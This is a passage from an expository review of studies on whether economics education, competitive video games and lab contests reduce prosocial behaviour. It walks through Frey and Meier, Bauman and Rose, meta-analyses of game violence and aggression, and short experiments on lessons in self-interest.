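One of Frey and Meier's own results also seems to conflict with their conclusion. Among students who changed their decision at least once, those in other subjects were about 12 percentage points more likely to give after their first semester than at their first decision, while economics and business students were only about 3 points more likely. Frey and Meier point out that new students make their first decision before they have met any fellow students, which could explain why it is less generous. But it is also the only decision students make before any economics lecture, so it is the natural baseline.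 With that baseline, the difference-in-differences is about −9 points, which would suggest that the first months of economics stopped students from becoming more generous. There probably was no effect of that size, because in the full records the gap between the groups narrowed after the first decision and was smallest after three years. Still, the estimate depends heavily on which semester counts as the start.

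Frey and Meier also separated economics students from business students. Both groups take the same courses for the first two years and then choose between the two subjects. Frey and Meier used records of those choices to see how each group had behaved before choosing. The table gives the share of decisions in which students gave to at least one fund.

| | First two years | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
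| Later chose economics | 73% | 66% |
| Later chose business | 61% | 54% |
| Other subjects | 71% | 70% |

In the first two years, future economics students gave about as often as everyone else, while future business students gave much less often. Business students therefore accounted for almost all of the selection effect, and most earlier experiments had not studied them. The two columns of the table do not cover the same people, so the 7-point fall in both groups does not show that individual students became less generous. When Frey and Meier followed individuals, neither group became significantly less generous relative to students of other subjects.

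Other subjects show similar declines. Among students entering the main stage, business students were 7.5 percentage points less likely to give than the trend among arts students would predict, and veterinary students were 8.0 points less likely. Among doctoral students, the shortfall was 12.1 points in law and 16.6 in medicine. These figures do not follow individuals, so some of the differences may reflect which students passed the exams. Veterinary students do not study *homo economicus*, yet their shortfall was about the same as that of business students, so comparing only those two groups would have given no reason to suspect that business courses did harm.

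Frey and Meier also ran an anonymous online survey of the students, with 2,321 usable replies. Economics and business students tended to be further to the right politically and more critical of the two funds, and students with these views were less likely to give. After Frey and Meier controlled for these views, income and expectations about other students, economics and business students were 11 percentage points *more* likely to give than others. The survey sample was not fully representative, and the economics and business students in it gave slightly more than others even before the adjustment. Still, the result suggests that some students may refuse to give because they think little of the funds, not because they care little about other people.

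### Donations at the University of Washington

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, applied Frey and Meier's approach to the University of Washington. When students there registered for classes each quarter, they could add $3 for WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 for Affordable Tuition Now (ATN), which lobbied for lower tuition and more financial aid. According to Bauman's figures, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On School's Function*, about 5 percent of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8 percent of other arts and sciences majors. For ATN, the shares were 10 and almost 15 percent.

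Bauman explains in *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, on Standup Economist, that the data covered 8,743 students and included each student's major and the dates of any economics courses. He and Rose could therefore compare the same student's giving before and after a microeconomics course. They found only a selection effect among economics majors, who gave less than other students but did not reduce their giving further after the courses. They found a training effect among students with other majors, who gave less after taking microeconomics.

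According to Guptara (2011), an introductory course lowered a non-major's likelihood of giving by 2 percent and an intermediate course lowered it by 3.7 to 7.9 percent. Guptara doesn't specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. If 15 percent of students give, a 2 percent relative reduction is 0.3 points, which would be hard to notice, while a 2-point reduction would mean losing about one donor in eight.

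Bauman suggested that economics seemed to affect only non-majors because they suffered a "loss of innocence" in their economics classes. On this account, majors may have absorbed the ideas earlier or chosen the subject because they already held them. Another possible explanation is that majors gave so rarely that their rate had little room to fall. The parallel-trends assumption may also fail for non-majors. They were not assigned to economics, and a student may take it in the same year that business starts to look more attractive than activism. Bauman argues that measuring the same student twice cancels out differences such as sex, race and income, but this doesn't account for a student's changing interests.

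The most heated objection was about the two groups that received the money. The economist Steve Landsburg complained that students who have studied the merits of capitalism are unlikely to support its critics, and that this doesn't make them greedy (Econlib, 2011). Bauman replied that the gap was similar in Zurich, where the funds helped needy students, and that a purely self-interested person would keep the $3 however good the cause.

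His second reply shows that someone who gives is not purely selfish, but people can decline for reasons other than selfishness. In the published paper, Bauman and Rose concede that economics training might reduce giving to a group like WashPIRG because students "become more educated" rather than more selfish. They consider ATN a better test, since any student could benefit from lower tuition. Majors were roughly a third less likely than others to give to either group, which would be surprising if dislike of WashPIRG's politics were the main reason. But that comparison is about majors, so it is weak evidence about why non-majors changed.

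Donations on a registration form and cooperation in a game probably don't measure quite the same thing. In both Zurich and Washington, women were less likely to give than comparable men, but in Frank and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, women were much more cooperative than men.

### Two recent studies with different results

Girardi and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in 2023, followed students in five courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst over a semester. Of the 295 students enrolled, 207 took part at both the start and the end (Girardi 2024). Four of the courses were in intermediate microeconomics, which Girardi says exposes undergraduates to *homo economicus* more intensively than any other course, and the fifth was in nutrition. The students played a trust game and a set of dictator games with charities for real money. They also earned money for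 correctly guessing what other players would do, so the researchers could measure expectations separately from generosity.

At the start of the semester, the economics students were much more favorable to markets than the nutrition students. They were also a little less generous and more likely to return trust, but these gaps were small and imprecisely estimated. Over the semester, the two groups' generosity, reciprocity and expectations changed by about the same amount. The only sign of a training effect was that the economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive immigration policy.

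The four economics courses also differed in content, according to the published paper's description, quoted in Sex, Drugs, Economics' *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023). Two used standard textbooks. A third used a textbook by Bowles and Halliday, who also co-wrote the study. Their book includes behavioral experiments and models of people who care about others. The fourth was an online course that added such material to a conventional syllabus. Content made no detectable difference, unlike in the Cornell survey, where the instructor's emphasis seemed to matter.

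*Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) followed more than 900 students in three successive cohorts of a bachelor's program in business and economics. Their prosocial values fell over time relative to those of a comparison group. The fall was larger among younger students and differed between majors such as accounting, finance and economics. An earlier version, *Isolating Nature from Nurture* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2022), reports that students of other disciplines showed no such fall, and that the school had for years included ethics, responsibility and sustainability in its teaching.

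| | Amherst | European business school |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One semester of intermediate microeconomics | Bachelor's program in business and economics |
| Students | 207, including the comparison group | More than 900, in three cohorts |
| Comparison group | A nutrition course | Comparable students of other disciplines |
| Main outcome | Paid games and paid guesses about others | Prosocial values |
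| Result | No discernible training effect | A fall relative to the comparison group |

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The most obvious difference is the length of the training. If three years of business and economics lowered a student's prosociality by 0.20 SD at an even pace, one semester would lower it by about 0.03 SD, which is too little for any study of this kind to detect. Girardi and colleagues note that a semester may be too short, or that the main effect may come from the introductory course, which students would usually have finished before the first measurement. They also point out that another study found a larger effect at the intermediate level than at the introductory level, as Bauman and Rose apparently did for non-majors.

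Low statistical power may matter just as much. In a version of the Amherst study with 202 students, only 46 were in the nutrition course, and the estimated effect on opinions about immigration had a standard error of 0.13 SD. If the researchers measured generosity equally precisely, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.36 SD. The two-year contest among students in Chile had an effect one third as large, which the Amherst study would have detected only about one time in seven. A study with 900 students and the same proportions would have about half the standard error and could reliably detect effects of around 0.17 SD. So the two results need not contradict each other, because a small training effect could exist and show up in only one of the studies.

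Low statistical power cannot explain every null result, because Frey and Meier had far more students than either of the other two studies and still found no training effect. Their estimate for economics students is compatible with a moderate fall in prosocial behaviour, but it is not evidence of one.

The two studies also differ in that Sundemo and Löfgren measured values, while Girardi and colleagues measured choices that cost money. Sundemo and Löfgren defend their measure by showing that students with more prosocial values gave more to a charity in a dictator game with real money. But this is a correlation between people, and it doesn't show that the same person gives less when their values score falls. Business students might learn to describe themselves as more hard-nosed while behaving as before, as Yezer and colleagues suspected of economics students' answers to the Cornell questions.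 Even if giving follows values, the relationship may be weak. With a correlation of 0.3, a fall of 0.20 SD in values would predict a fall of only 0.06 SD in giving.

By contrast, the Berlin comparison found that first-term and final-term business students differed in their giving but not in their broad values. This makes it harder to believe that values always change first and behavior follows, but it doesn't refute Sundemo and Löfgren, because the comparison didn't follow individuals.

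Age could explain part of the conflict. Sundemo and Löfgren found the largest changes among the youngest students, and students who take intermediate microeconomics are past their introductory courses. But young students also change most for other reasons, such as leaving home, so an age difference is convincing evidence of a training effect only if the comparison group is equally young.

The students' majors also differed. The Amherst courses were in economics, while the European program also covered accounting, finance and management. Business students in Zurich stood out too, but because of selection. *Are Business Students More Self-Interested Than Law Students?* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2025) followed business and law students through a standard microeconomics course and found a selection effect but no training effect. One economics course therefore does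 not always change business students, and the business content or the length of the program in Sundemo and Löfgren's study may matter more than the economics.

Law students are a debatable comparison group, however. In Zurich they gave about as rarely as economics students, and as the law students advanced, their giving also fell short of the trend among arts students. If studying law also makes students less generous, comparing business students with them would hide a real training effect. Nutrition students could bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because people who choose a health-related subject may become more caring as they study it. That would exaggerate any harm from economics, so it cannot explain why Girardi and colleagues found none.

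Amherst may also be an unusual place to test the idea. *Sex, Drugs, Economics* points out that Amherst's economics department is known for departing from mainstream economics. Students who choose it may resist the standard model, and lecturers may teach even a conventional textbook critically. The objection is reasonable, but the business school in Sundemo and Löfgren's study also tried to counteract selfishness through its ethics teaching, and its students changed anyway.

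There are also reasons to expect economics lessons alone to have little effect. Yezer and colleagues observe that microeconomics assumes self-interest but also teaches that voluntary trade benefits both sides. Girardi adds that students may recognize that a model is a simplification. Both arguments apply less clearly to a business degree that ends in a competition for jobs at banks and consulting firms.

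Judging by these two studies, one semester of intermediate microeconomics probably doesn't make students much less generous, though it could make them slightly so. Several years in a business and economics program can make students value helping others less than comparable students do, but nobody has shown that they then behave less generously. The results also don't show that economic theory is the cause. Friends, internships and career plans come with the degree too, and following the same students for longer cannot separate their effects from those of the lessons.

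## Studies that follow video game players over time

Video game players practice beating opponents, often for hundreds of hours, so they offer a closer test than economics students do of whether practice at winning changes how people treat others. Researchers who follow players over time usually measure *aggression*, meaning actions intended to harm others, rather than prosocial behavior. A boy who gets into fights may also share his lunch, so more aggression does not always mean less prosocial behavior. Most of these researchers sort games by how violent the games are, and only a few have looked at how competitive they are.

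### Adjusting for earlier aggression

A typical study surveys teenagers about their games and their aggression, then surveys them again months or years later. Correlating play at the first survey with aggression at the second would be misleading, because aggressive teenagers may choose violent games. Researchers therefore estimate

aggression₂ = a + b × aggression₁ + c × play₁ + e

where the subscripts number the surveys and e is unexplained variation. When all the measures are in standard deviations, c is a *standardized coefficient*. A value of 0.08 means that if two teenagers were equally aggressive at the first survey and one of them played 1 SD more, that one scores 0.08 SD higher on aggression at the second. Researchers often estimate the reverse as well, with later play as the outcome, to see whether aggressive teenagers move toward violent games. The two equations together make up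 a *cross-lagged panel model*.

Adjusting for earlier aggression removes only part of the selection effect. A teenager's score reflects both his usual level of aggression and whatever happened that month, so two teenagers with the same score can have different usual levels. If teenagers with a high usual level prefer violent games, then among those with the same score, the ones who play more violent games will tend to have higher usual levels. Their play will then predict later aggression even if it doesn't cause any.

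This can produce a coefficient of realistic size. Suppose play has no effect at all. Aggression scores at the two surveys correlate at 0.6 because each teenager has a stable usual level, and play correlates at 0.2 with both scores because aggressive teenagers like violent games. The regression then gives

c = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.083.

Both inputs are plausible. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, cite a pooled correlation of 0.21 between violent play and self-reported aggression. In *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, which surveyed Chinese students three times, the coefficients linking students' earlier scores to their later scores on the same measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.73.

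### Differences between people and changes within a person

Suppose Adam plays violent games for 2 hours a week in spring and 4 hours in autumn, and scores 1.5 out of 5 for aggression both times. Ben plays for 10 hours a week in spring and 12 in autumn, and scores 3.5 both times. Ben plays 8 more hours a week than Adam and scores 2 points higher, but neither boy's score changes when he plays 2 more hours a week himself.

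Comparing Adam with Ben shows a *between-person association*, a link between how much people usually play and how aggressive they usually are. A *within-person effect* is a change in someone's aggression after they play more than they usually do. The worry about competitive training is about within-person effects, but a between-person association can arise entirely from selection.

The Amherst researchers separated the two by giving each economics student a baseline. Researchers on video games do something similar with the *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, which splits each score into three parts:

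playᵢₜ = average playₜ + Pᵢ + pᵢₜ

aggressionᵢₜ = average aggressionₜ + Aᵢ + aᵢₜ

Here Pᵢ and Aᵢ are how far person i usually is from the average, and pᵢₜ and aᵢₜ are how far he is from his own usual level at survey t. The correlation between P and A is the between-person association. The within-person effect is c in

aₜ = b × aₜ₋₁ + c × pₜ₋₁ + e.

Estimating this model requires at least three surveys. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024) report in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?* that most earlier studies had only two.

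Like the baselines for economics students, the model removes stable differences between people but not things that change. In *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect on Aggressive Affect*, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) note that someone who gains leisure time may play more and also feel less frustrated, which would hide a harmful effect of the game. The model also can't detect effects that occurred before the first survey. If years of play had already made Ben more aggressive by then, the increase would be part of his usual level.

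### The two meta-analyses

Two teams have pooled the studies that adjust for earlier aggression. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) included only studies of physical aggression, with surveys 3 months to 4 years apart. The team chose studies that were not open to some of the criticisms of the field, which Hull told Scientific American he kept reading and thought were untrue. When they adjusted only for earlier aggression, the average coefficient between violent game play and later physical aggression was 0.113 if they assumed one true effect in all studies, and 0.106 if they let the effect vary between studies. Adding every other available control variable lowered these to 0.080 and 0.078.

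Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, added newer studies and some that the first team had missed. They also disputed several of the first team's figures, which were higher than those in the original papers. The table uses the estimates from each team that include control variables and allow the true effect to vary between studies.

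| | Prescott and colleagues | Drummond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies or samples | 24 | 28 |
| Young people | Over 17,000 | About 21,000 |
| Average coefficient | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.053 to 0.102 | 0.034 to 0.084 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.61% | 0.35% |
| Conclusion | Violent play is linked to more physical aggression later | No meaningful long-term link |

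The estimates are close, and their intervals overlap. Drummond and colleagues correctly point out that their estimate explains about 43 percent less variance, but that figure makes a difference of a quarter of a percentage point sound large. If aggression scores follow a bell curve, a teenager who plays 1 SD more than average would end up more aggressive than 53 percent of otherwise similar teenagers on the first estimate, and 52 percent on the second.

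The teams disagree mainly about how to interpret such a small effect. Drummond and colleagues decided before their analysis to treat any effect below 0.10 as too small to support the hypothesis. They admit the threshold is debatable, and report that one reviewer wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. Lacko and colleagues use a guide made for within-person cross-lagged effects, in which 0.03 is small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large. A coefficient of 0.078 is therefore too small to support the hypothesis under Drummond's threshold, but medium under the guide Lacko and colleagues use.

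The small size of the effect is not, by itself, a good reason to dismiss it. Even on the lower estimate, a heavy player (1 SD above average) and a light player (1 SD below) would differ by 0.12 SD in aggression, which is about the size of the drop in prosociality among Chilean students under the rank-based policy. Small effects can also build up. If play added 0.06 SD of aggression every year, and 60 percent of any increase carried over to the next year, the total would approach 0.06 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.15 SD. Drummond and colleagues looked for this buildup and found slightly smaller effects in longer studies, but the trend was so weak that they concluded study length hardly mattered.

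Their better argument is that flaws in the studies could produce a coefficient this small. The average was 0.113 in the 11 samples where researchers could adapt the aggression measure from study to study, and 0.026 in the 17 samples with a fixed measure. It was also lower when independent raters, rather than the players, rated how violent the games were (0.028 against 0.079). The ten samples that met at least three of six quality criteria had an average of 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero, though this last comparison was exploratory.

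However, the quality of these studies is hard to separate from the researchers' views. Papers that cited no conflicting research reported larger effects (0.114 against 0.032), which suggests that expectations influenced results. Skeptics' expectations could have influenced their results too. Only two of the studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan in advance. Both found no effect, and Ferguson, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, wrote or co-wrote both. Prescott, Sargent and Hull had also published their own study linking games to bad behavior. Dartmouth's *Children’s Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018), the university's announcement of the first meta-analysis, calls the skeptics "a vocal minority."

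The ethnic differences illustrate how much the measures matter. Prescott and colleagues found the largest effect among white participants and none among Hispanic participants, though the difference was statistically significant only when they assumed that all the studies shared one true effect. Drummond and colleagues note that most of the Hispanic samples came from one city in Texas, where researchers had used an established clinical checklist. The checklist seems a more likely explanation for the lower estimate than Hispanic teenagers being unaffected by video games.

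Even a reliable average of 0.06 or 0.08 would not show that games cause aggression. The calculation above assumed that play has no effect, and stable differences between teenagers still produced 0.083. The control variables should remove some of those differences, but probably not all.

### Newer studies and the disputes about them

Three later studies dealt with some of these problems, and each found no effect of violent play on aggression.

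| | British teenagers | Online shooter players | Czech adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Przybylski and Weinstein | Johannes and colleagues | Lacko and colleagues |
| Participants | 1,004, aged 14 and 15 | 2,580, average age 33 | 3,010, aged 11 to 16 at the start |
| Surveys | One | Three in six weeks | Four in 18 months |
| Measure of play | Hours, with official violence ratings | Time recorded on the companies' servers | Rating of the most violent game named |
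| Measure of aggression | A parent's or other carer's rating of behavior | Own rating of how often they felt angry | Own rating of physical and verbal aggression |
| Standardized estimate | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.13), the larger of two games | −0.08, −0.02 and 0.06 for physical aggression |

Przybylski and Weinstein published a *registered report*, in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect any data. They wanted to prevent researchers from choosing, perhaps without noticing, the measure that gives the expected answer. Papers based on one large dataset from Singapore, for example, had measured violent play in different ways. In Przybylski and Weinstein's own survey, teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time on games were rated as more aggressive (a correlation of 0.25). Without a fixed plan, the researchers could have reported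 that as their main result.

The study surveyed each family only once, so it couldn't measure change over time. The researchers designed it to detect a correlation of about 0.20, and the results rule out one that large. But the interval reaches 0.10, so the results are compatible with both meta-analyses. Carers also rated how considerate and helpful the teenagers were, which is one of the few direct measures of prosocial behavior in this research. Those ratings had no significant relation to playing violent games either.

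The main objection to this study is overcontrol. Before any adjustment, violent play and aggressive behavior correlated at 0.08. Przybylski and Weinstein then adjusted for sex and for the teenagers' own ratings of their anger, hostility, and physical and verbal aggression. If violent games make a teenager angry and his anger leads to fights, comparing him with equally angry teenagers hides the effect of the games. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyzes the British data without this overcontrol, codes the games' violence in more detail, and reports a positive relationship.

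The criticism is fair, but removing the adjustment creates the opposite problem, because aggressive teenagers who prefer violent games then count as evidence of harm. A single survey can't show which adjustment is right. The reanalysis was also designed after the data were public and the original result was known, which registered reports are meant to avoid.

People are bad at estimating how much they play, so Johannes and colleagues used play records that two companies supplied for the online shooters *Apex Legends* and *Outriders*. Every two weeks, players reported how often they had felt angry, on a scale from 1 to 7. When they played an hour a day more than usual, they later reported about 0.01 to 0.02 points less anger, a negligible change.

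That figure greatly understates the uncertainty. At the unfavorable end of the interval for *Apex Legends*, only 1.6 extra hours a day would make a player half a point angrier. Fewer than 3 percent of invited *Outriders* players and 0.2 percent of invited *Apex Legends* players agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of the final sample completed the third survey. Players who find the games relaxing may have been more willing to participate. The typical participant had also been playing video games for 25 years, so any lasting change in character would probably have happened long before the study. Feeling angrier also does not necessarily lead someone to hurt others.

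The Czech study is the most informative of the three because it covers adolescents, lasts longer and separates changes within a person from differences between people. Every six months, Lacko and colleagues asked participants to name up to three games they played most, and scored each person from 0 to 5 by the most violent game they named. Adolescents who usually played more violent games were also usually more physically aggressive (a correlation of 0.24). But when an adolescent's games became more violent than usual for them, their aggression and empathy six months later didn't change significantly. The reverse effects were inconsistent, with a rise in physical aggression predicting less violent games between the first two surveys and more violent games between the last two.

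The estimates for physical aggression have margins of error of about 0.08 to 0.10, so the study could have missed a small effect. Only 1,052 of the 3,010 adolescents took part in the final survey. Lacko and colleagues didn't record how long anyone played, and the early surveys took place during the pandemic.

Other within-person studies have had mixed results. According to Lacko and colleagues, Teng and colleagues (2019) found that a rise in violent play was followed by a rise in aggression, but players rated the violence of their own games. In *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, Kersten and Greitemeyer questioned players over 27 sessions and found an effect of 0.01 in one study and no significant effect in another.

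In *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), Teng and Bushman reanalyzed the Czech data. They objected to the missing data, the measures and the number of variables in the model, and used a simpler model and a different score for violent play. They also found a strong positive link between violent play and aggression when comparing different people. Within the same person, however, more violent play was followed by *less* aggression and less cognitive empathy (the ability to understand what others feel).

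That result is awkward for defenders of the *General Aggression Model*, the theory that repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily and eventually changes personality. Teng and Bushman argued that the adolescents were already partway through a long process when they were surveyed, and that harm from earlier years therefore appears as a difference between people.

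In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied that the reanalysis contained errors. One participant's games had ratings of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's data gave 4. The drop in empathy disappeared in a stricter version of their model. If harm built up with age, the older adolescents should also have shown it, but neither team found this. Lacko and colleagues conceded that their own results changed somewhat with how they scored violent play, though no version consistently supported the theory.

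The reply is convincing about the calculations. Lacko and colleagues are also right that the theory becomes untestable if its supporters count any result in its favor, whether aggression rises, falls or stays the same. The data can't show whether harm came earlier, because many participants had surely played for years before the first survey. Frey and Meier could observe students in Zurich before their first economics lecture, but researchers have no comparable starting point for most gamers. A trial can create one by assigning people to play, as researchers did in one two-month trial.

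### Competitive games

Far fewer studies have followed players to test the effects of competition than of violence, although competition is more relevant to the concern about competitive training. In *Demolishing the Competition*, Adachi and Willoughby (2013) surveyed 1,492 Canadian high school students every year from grade 9 to grade 12. Students who played competitive video games more were more aggressive later, after adjustment for earlier aggression. So were students who gambled competitively, which suggests that the link doesn't require on-screen violence.

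Aggression also predicted later competitive play and gambling. Adachi and Willoughby concluded that competition makes students more aggressive and that aggressive students choose competition. That may be right, but stable differences between students would produce the same pattern. In the earlier calculation, neither play nor aggression affected the other, yet each would have predicted the other in a regression of this kind. The gambling result makes this explanation more plausible, because teenagers who gamble are probably more inclined to take risks and break rules in general.

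Willoughby, Adachi and Good (2012), in *Longitudinal Study of the Association Between Violent Video Game Play and Aggression Among Adolescents*, studied violent games in a sample with the same number of students, the same share of girls and the same school years. The two papers almost certainly describe the same people, so they are not independent evidence. A survey can separate the effects of violence and competition only if enough students play games with one and not the other.

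In *The Longitudinal Association Between Competitive Video Game Play and Aggression Among Adolescents*, Adachi and Willoughby (2016) extended the work to 1,132 young adults, whom they surveyed annually over four years. When Drummond and colleagues tried to check the reported effect sizes, they learned that the original data had been lost.

In contrast, *Gaining a Competitive Edge* (2019) found that children who named a competitive game at the start tended to have fewer conduct problems and better relations with other children later. This may be because playing against friends is also a way of spending time with them, and children may get different things from it than teenagers do. The researchers recorded only whether a child named a competitive game, not how much winning mattered to the child.

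Selection has some direct support. Breuer, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2015), in *Violent video games and physical aggression*, followed 276 German players for a year. Among those aged 14 to 17, physical aggression predicted playing violent games later, but playing violent games didn't predict later aggression. With so few players, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.08, so it is better evidence that selection happens than that games have no effect.

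### Crime after game releases

Some researchers use crime reports instead of surveys and look at whether crime rises when people play violent games more, for example in the weeks after a popular release. Przybylski and Weinstein note that such data support conclusions about communities rather than individuals. Suppose a city has 400 assaults a month, players of a new game normally commit a tenth of them, and the game makes each player 5 percent more likely to assault someone. That adds 2 assaults a month, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 20 in either direction. The total could even fall if the players also stayed at home on a tenth of the evenings when they would have gone out. They would then commit about 38 assaults instead of 40, although every one of them had become more aggressive.

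## Short experiments with economics lessons and contests

Researchers who follow economics students or gamers can measure them many times but can't decide who gets the training. In an experiment, they can assign the training at random. With enough participants, this makes the groups similar at the start, even in ways nobody measured, such as a fading interest in good causes. The researchers therefore don't have to assume that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

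If two groups of 50 people get identical training, their averages will typically differ by about 0.2 SD by chance, which is more than the effect of two years under the rank-based policy in Chile. With 1,000 people in each group, the typical difference is under 0.05 SD.

The main limitation of the experiments below is that they are short. The training lasts minutes and participants make their choices right after it, so a drop in giving could be lasting or could soon wear off. Participants also know that researchers are watching and may do what they think the researchers want, which is called a *demand effect*. These experiments can show that a lesson or a contest changes behavior at all, and researchers can vary one ingredient at a time to find out why. Whatever their results, they are poor evidence about the effects of years of training.

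### A short lesson in self-interest

Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, randomly assigned 276 students at Santa Clara University to one of three short lessons. Before the lesson, the students played the ultimatum game in both roles, the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game, with about $20 at stake in each. They then read the lesson on a computer screen and played all the games again with new random partners. They did not learn the result of any game until the end.

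The self-interest lesson, headed "How to play games such as those you just played," taught that economists assume everyone is self-interested and tries to maximize their payments, and it worked through the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game on that basis. Another lesson with the same heading described how people play in real experiments, for example that proposers at one university offered about 45 percent on average. The control lesson explained how economists write games down and gave no hint about how to play. None of the lessons worked through the dictator game or the public goods game, so a change in those games would be a spillover rather than imitation of a worked example.

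| | Self-interest lesson, before and after | Control lesson, before and after | Extra change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: average offer | $8.76, $4.70 | $8.37, $7.76 | −$3.45 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | $4.37, $2.65 | $4.69, $4.01 | −$1.19 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share defecting | 59%, 82% | 63%, 74% | +12 points |
| Dictator game: average gift | $4.89, $3.10 | $5.07, $4.72 | −$1.43 |
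| Public goods game: average contribution | $6.99, $5.99 | $6.83, $6.45 | −$0.62 |

(The extra change in the second row leaves out a few students whose answers gave no clear minimum.)

The lesson lowered ultimatum offers by about 0.9 standard deviations and dictator gifts by about 0.3. The rise in defection falls just short of statistical significance, though it is significant among students who answered the comprehension questions correctly. The drop in public goods contributions is about 0.1 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about $1.76 to a rise of $0.52, so the effect could be as large as the one on dictator gifts. Ifcher and Zarghamee also suggest that students may not have seen how to apply a lesson about two players to a game with four.

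The dictator game is the most informative of the four because the dictator doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. Ifcher and Zarghamee conclude that exposure to the assumption of self-interest is enough to make people give less, even if their expectations of others don't change. In Gerlach's experiment, lower expectations seemed to explain about half of the gap between economics students and others. The two results are compatible because the other half of Gerlach's gap was left unexplained.

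The lesson's heading is close to an instruction, though, and students who had just read "how to play" may have taken selfishness for the correct answer. The lesson about real behavior described roughly what students were already doing, so it would have barely changed their choices, as happened, if they followed whichever guide they read. Ifcher and Zarghamee reply that lecturers have the same authority over students, so a demand effect may be part of how economics teaching works. That is a fair defense of the experiment as a model of a classroom. The experiment is less convincing as evidence that students would then be less kind to a friend who needs help, because the lesson didn't tell them how to act in that situation.

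Before the lesson, students who had already taken economics or game theory were more selfish than the others in several of the games, as in the comparisons of economics students with other students. The lesson changed them at least as much as it changed everyone else. If economics courses had already made a lasting change by teaching the same assumption, the lesson should have changed these students less. Perhaps the assumption has to be fresh in their minds to affect their choices.

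The lesson also had more effect on generous students. At the start of the session, everyone could donate up to $5 to a university fund. Students who gave $2 or more cut their dictator gifts by $2.94 after the self-interest lesson, while students who gave nothing cut theirs by $0.71. The non-donors had less room to cut, because they gave dictator partners only about $3 to begin with. Nobody could donate again after the lesson, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson would have reduced giving to a real cause.

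Responders accepted 66 percent of the second-round offers from proposers who had read the lesson, compared with 85 percent of the control group's offers. These proposers earned about the same on average as the control group ($9.46 against $9.73), while their responders got half as much.

Ifcher and Zarghamee leave open how long the effect lasts. The Amherst study found no training effect after a semester, and it would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a lasting effect of 0.3 SD on generosity. So the effect of the lesson may well fade, although the study could have missed a lasting one.

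### Contests followed by a choice about others

Unlike a lesson, which tells people how to behave, a contest gives them practice at beating others and leaves them to draw their own conclusions. Outside the laboratory, people partly choose their contests, and less prosocial people might choose more of them. Demiral, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Competitiveness and Social Preferences*, found little sign of this among 398 participants, who played the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma and got a score from 0 (selfish) to 4 (prosocial). At least five days later, they added up numbers for money and decided how much of their pay should depend on winning. Each extra point of prosociality went with staking about 2 percentage points *more* of their pay on competition, but this link was not significant in either version of the experiment alone. However, choosing to compete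 for three minutes is quite different from choosing a career in sales, so the result may not apply to choices like that.

*The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes* (Buser and Dreber, 2016) tested whether a contest changes how people treat others who had no part in it. The experiment recruited 1,700 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave them two minutes to set as many slider bars as they could to exactly 50. People in the control group earned 4 cents for each correct slider. In the contest, people earned 16 cents per slider if they beat three others and nothing if they didn't. In a lottery version, one person in four, chosen at random, earned 16 cents per slider. Everyone then received 80 cents to play a public goods game with three people they had not met in the first task.

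The control group put an average of 52 cents in the pot, compared with 46 cents for the contest group (a drop of about 0.17 SD) and 45 cents for the lottery group. In another version, people learned whether they had won before deciding how much to give. Winners gave 44 cents and losers 42, a difference that could be chance. The contest didn't make anyone work better, so in this setting it lowered contributions without any benefit.

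A follow-up experiment with 1,605 new participants, none of whom competed, makes these results harder to interpret. Participants unscrambled sentences for 10 cents each, and some received a set in which half the sentences contained words like "rivalry" or "tournament." Those participants later gave about 7 cents less. Telling participants that they would be in a group of four throughout the study, with no mention of competition, lowered giving by about 8 cents. Doing both lowered giving no more than doing either one alone.

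Buser and Dreber infer that contests bring to mind competitive norms that carry over to the next task. But their control participants worked alone for their own pay, while people in the contest and the lottery read about other participants as soon as they learned how they would be paid. If a remark about a group can lower giving by 8 cents, it could account for the whole effect of the contest. And if unscrambling ten sentences has as large an effect as competing, competing probably doesn't change people's character.

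The public goods result could also reflect changed expectations about the other players. All three came from the same version of the experiment, so someone who had just competed may have expected them to contribute less too. A dictator game would have removed this ambiguity. A referee suggested one, but Buser and Dreber left it for later work.

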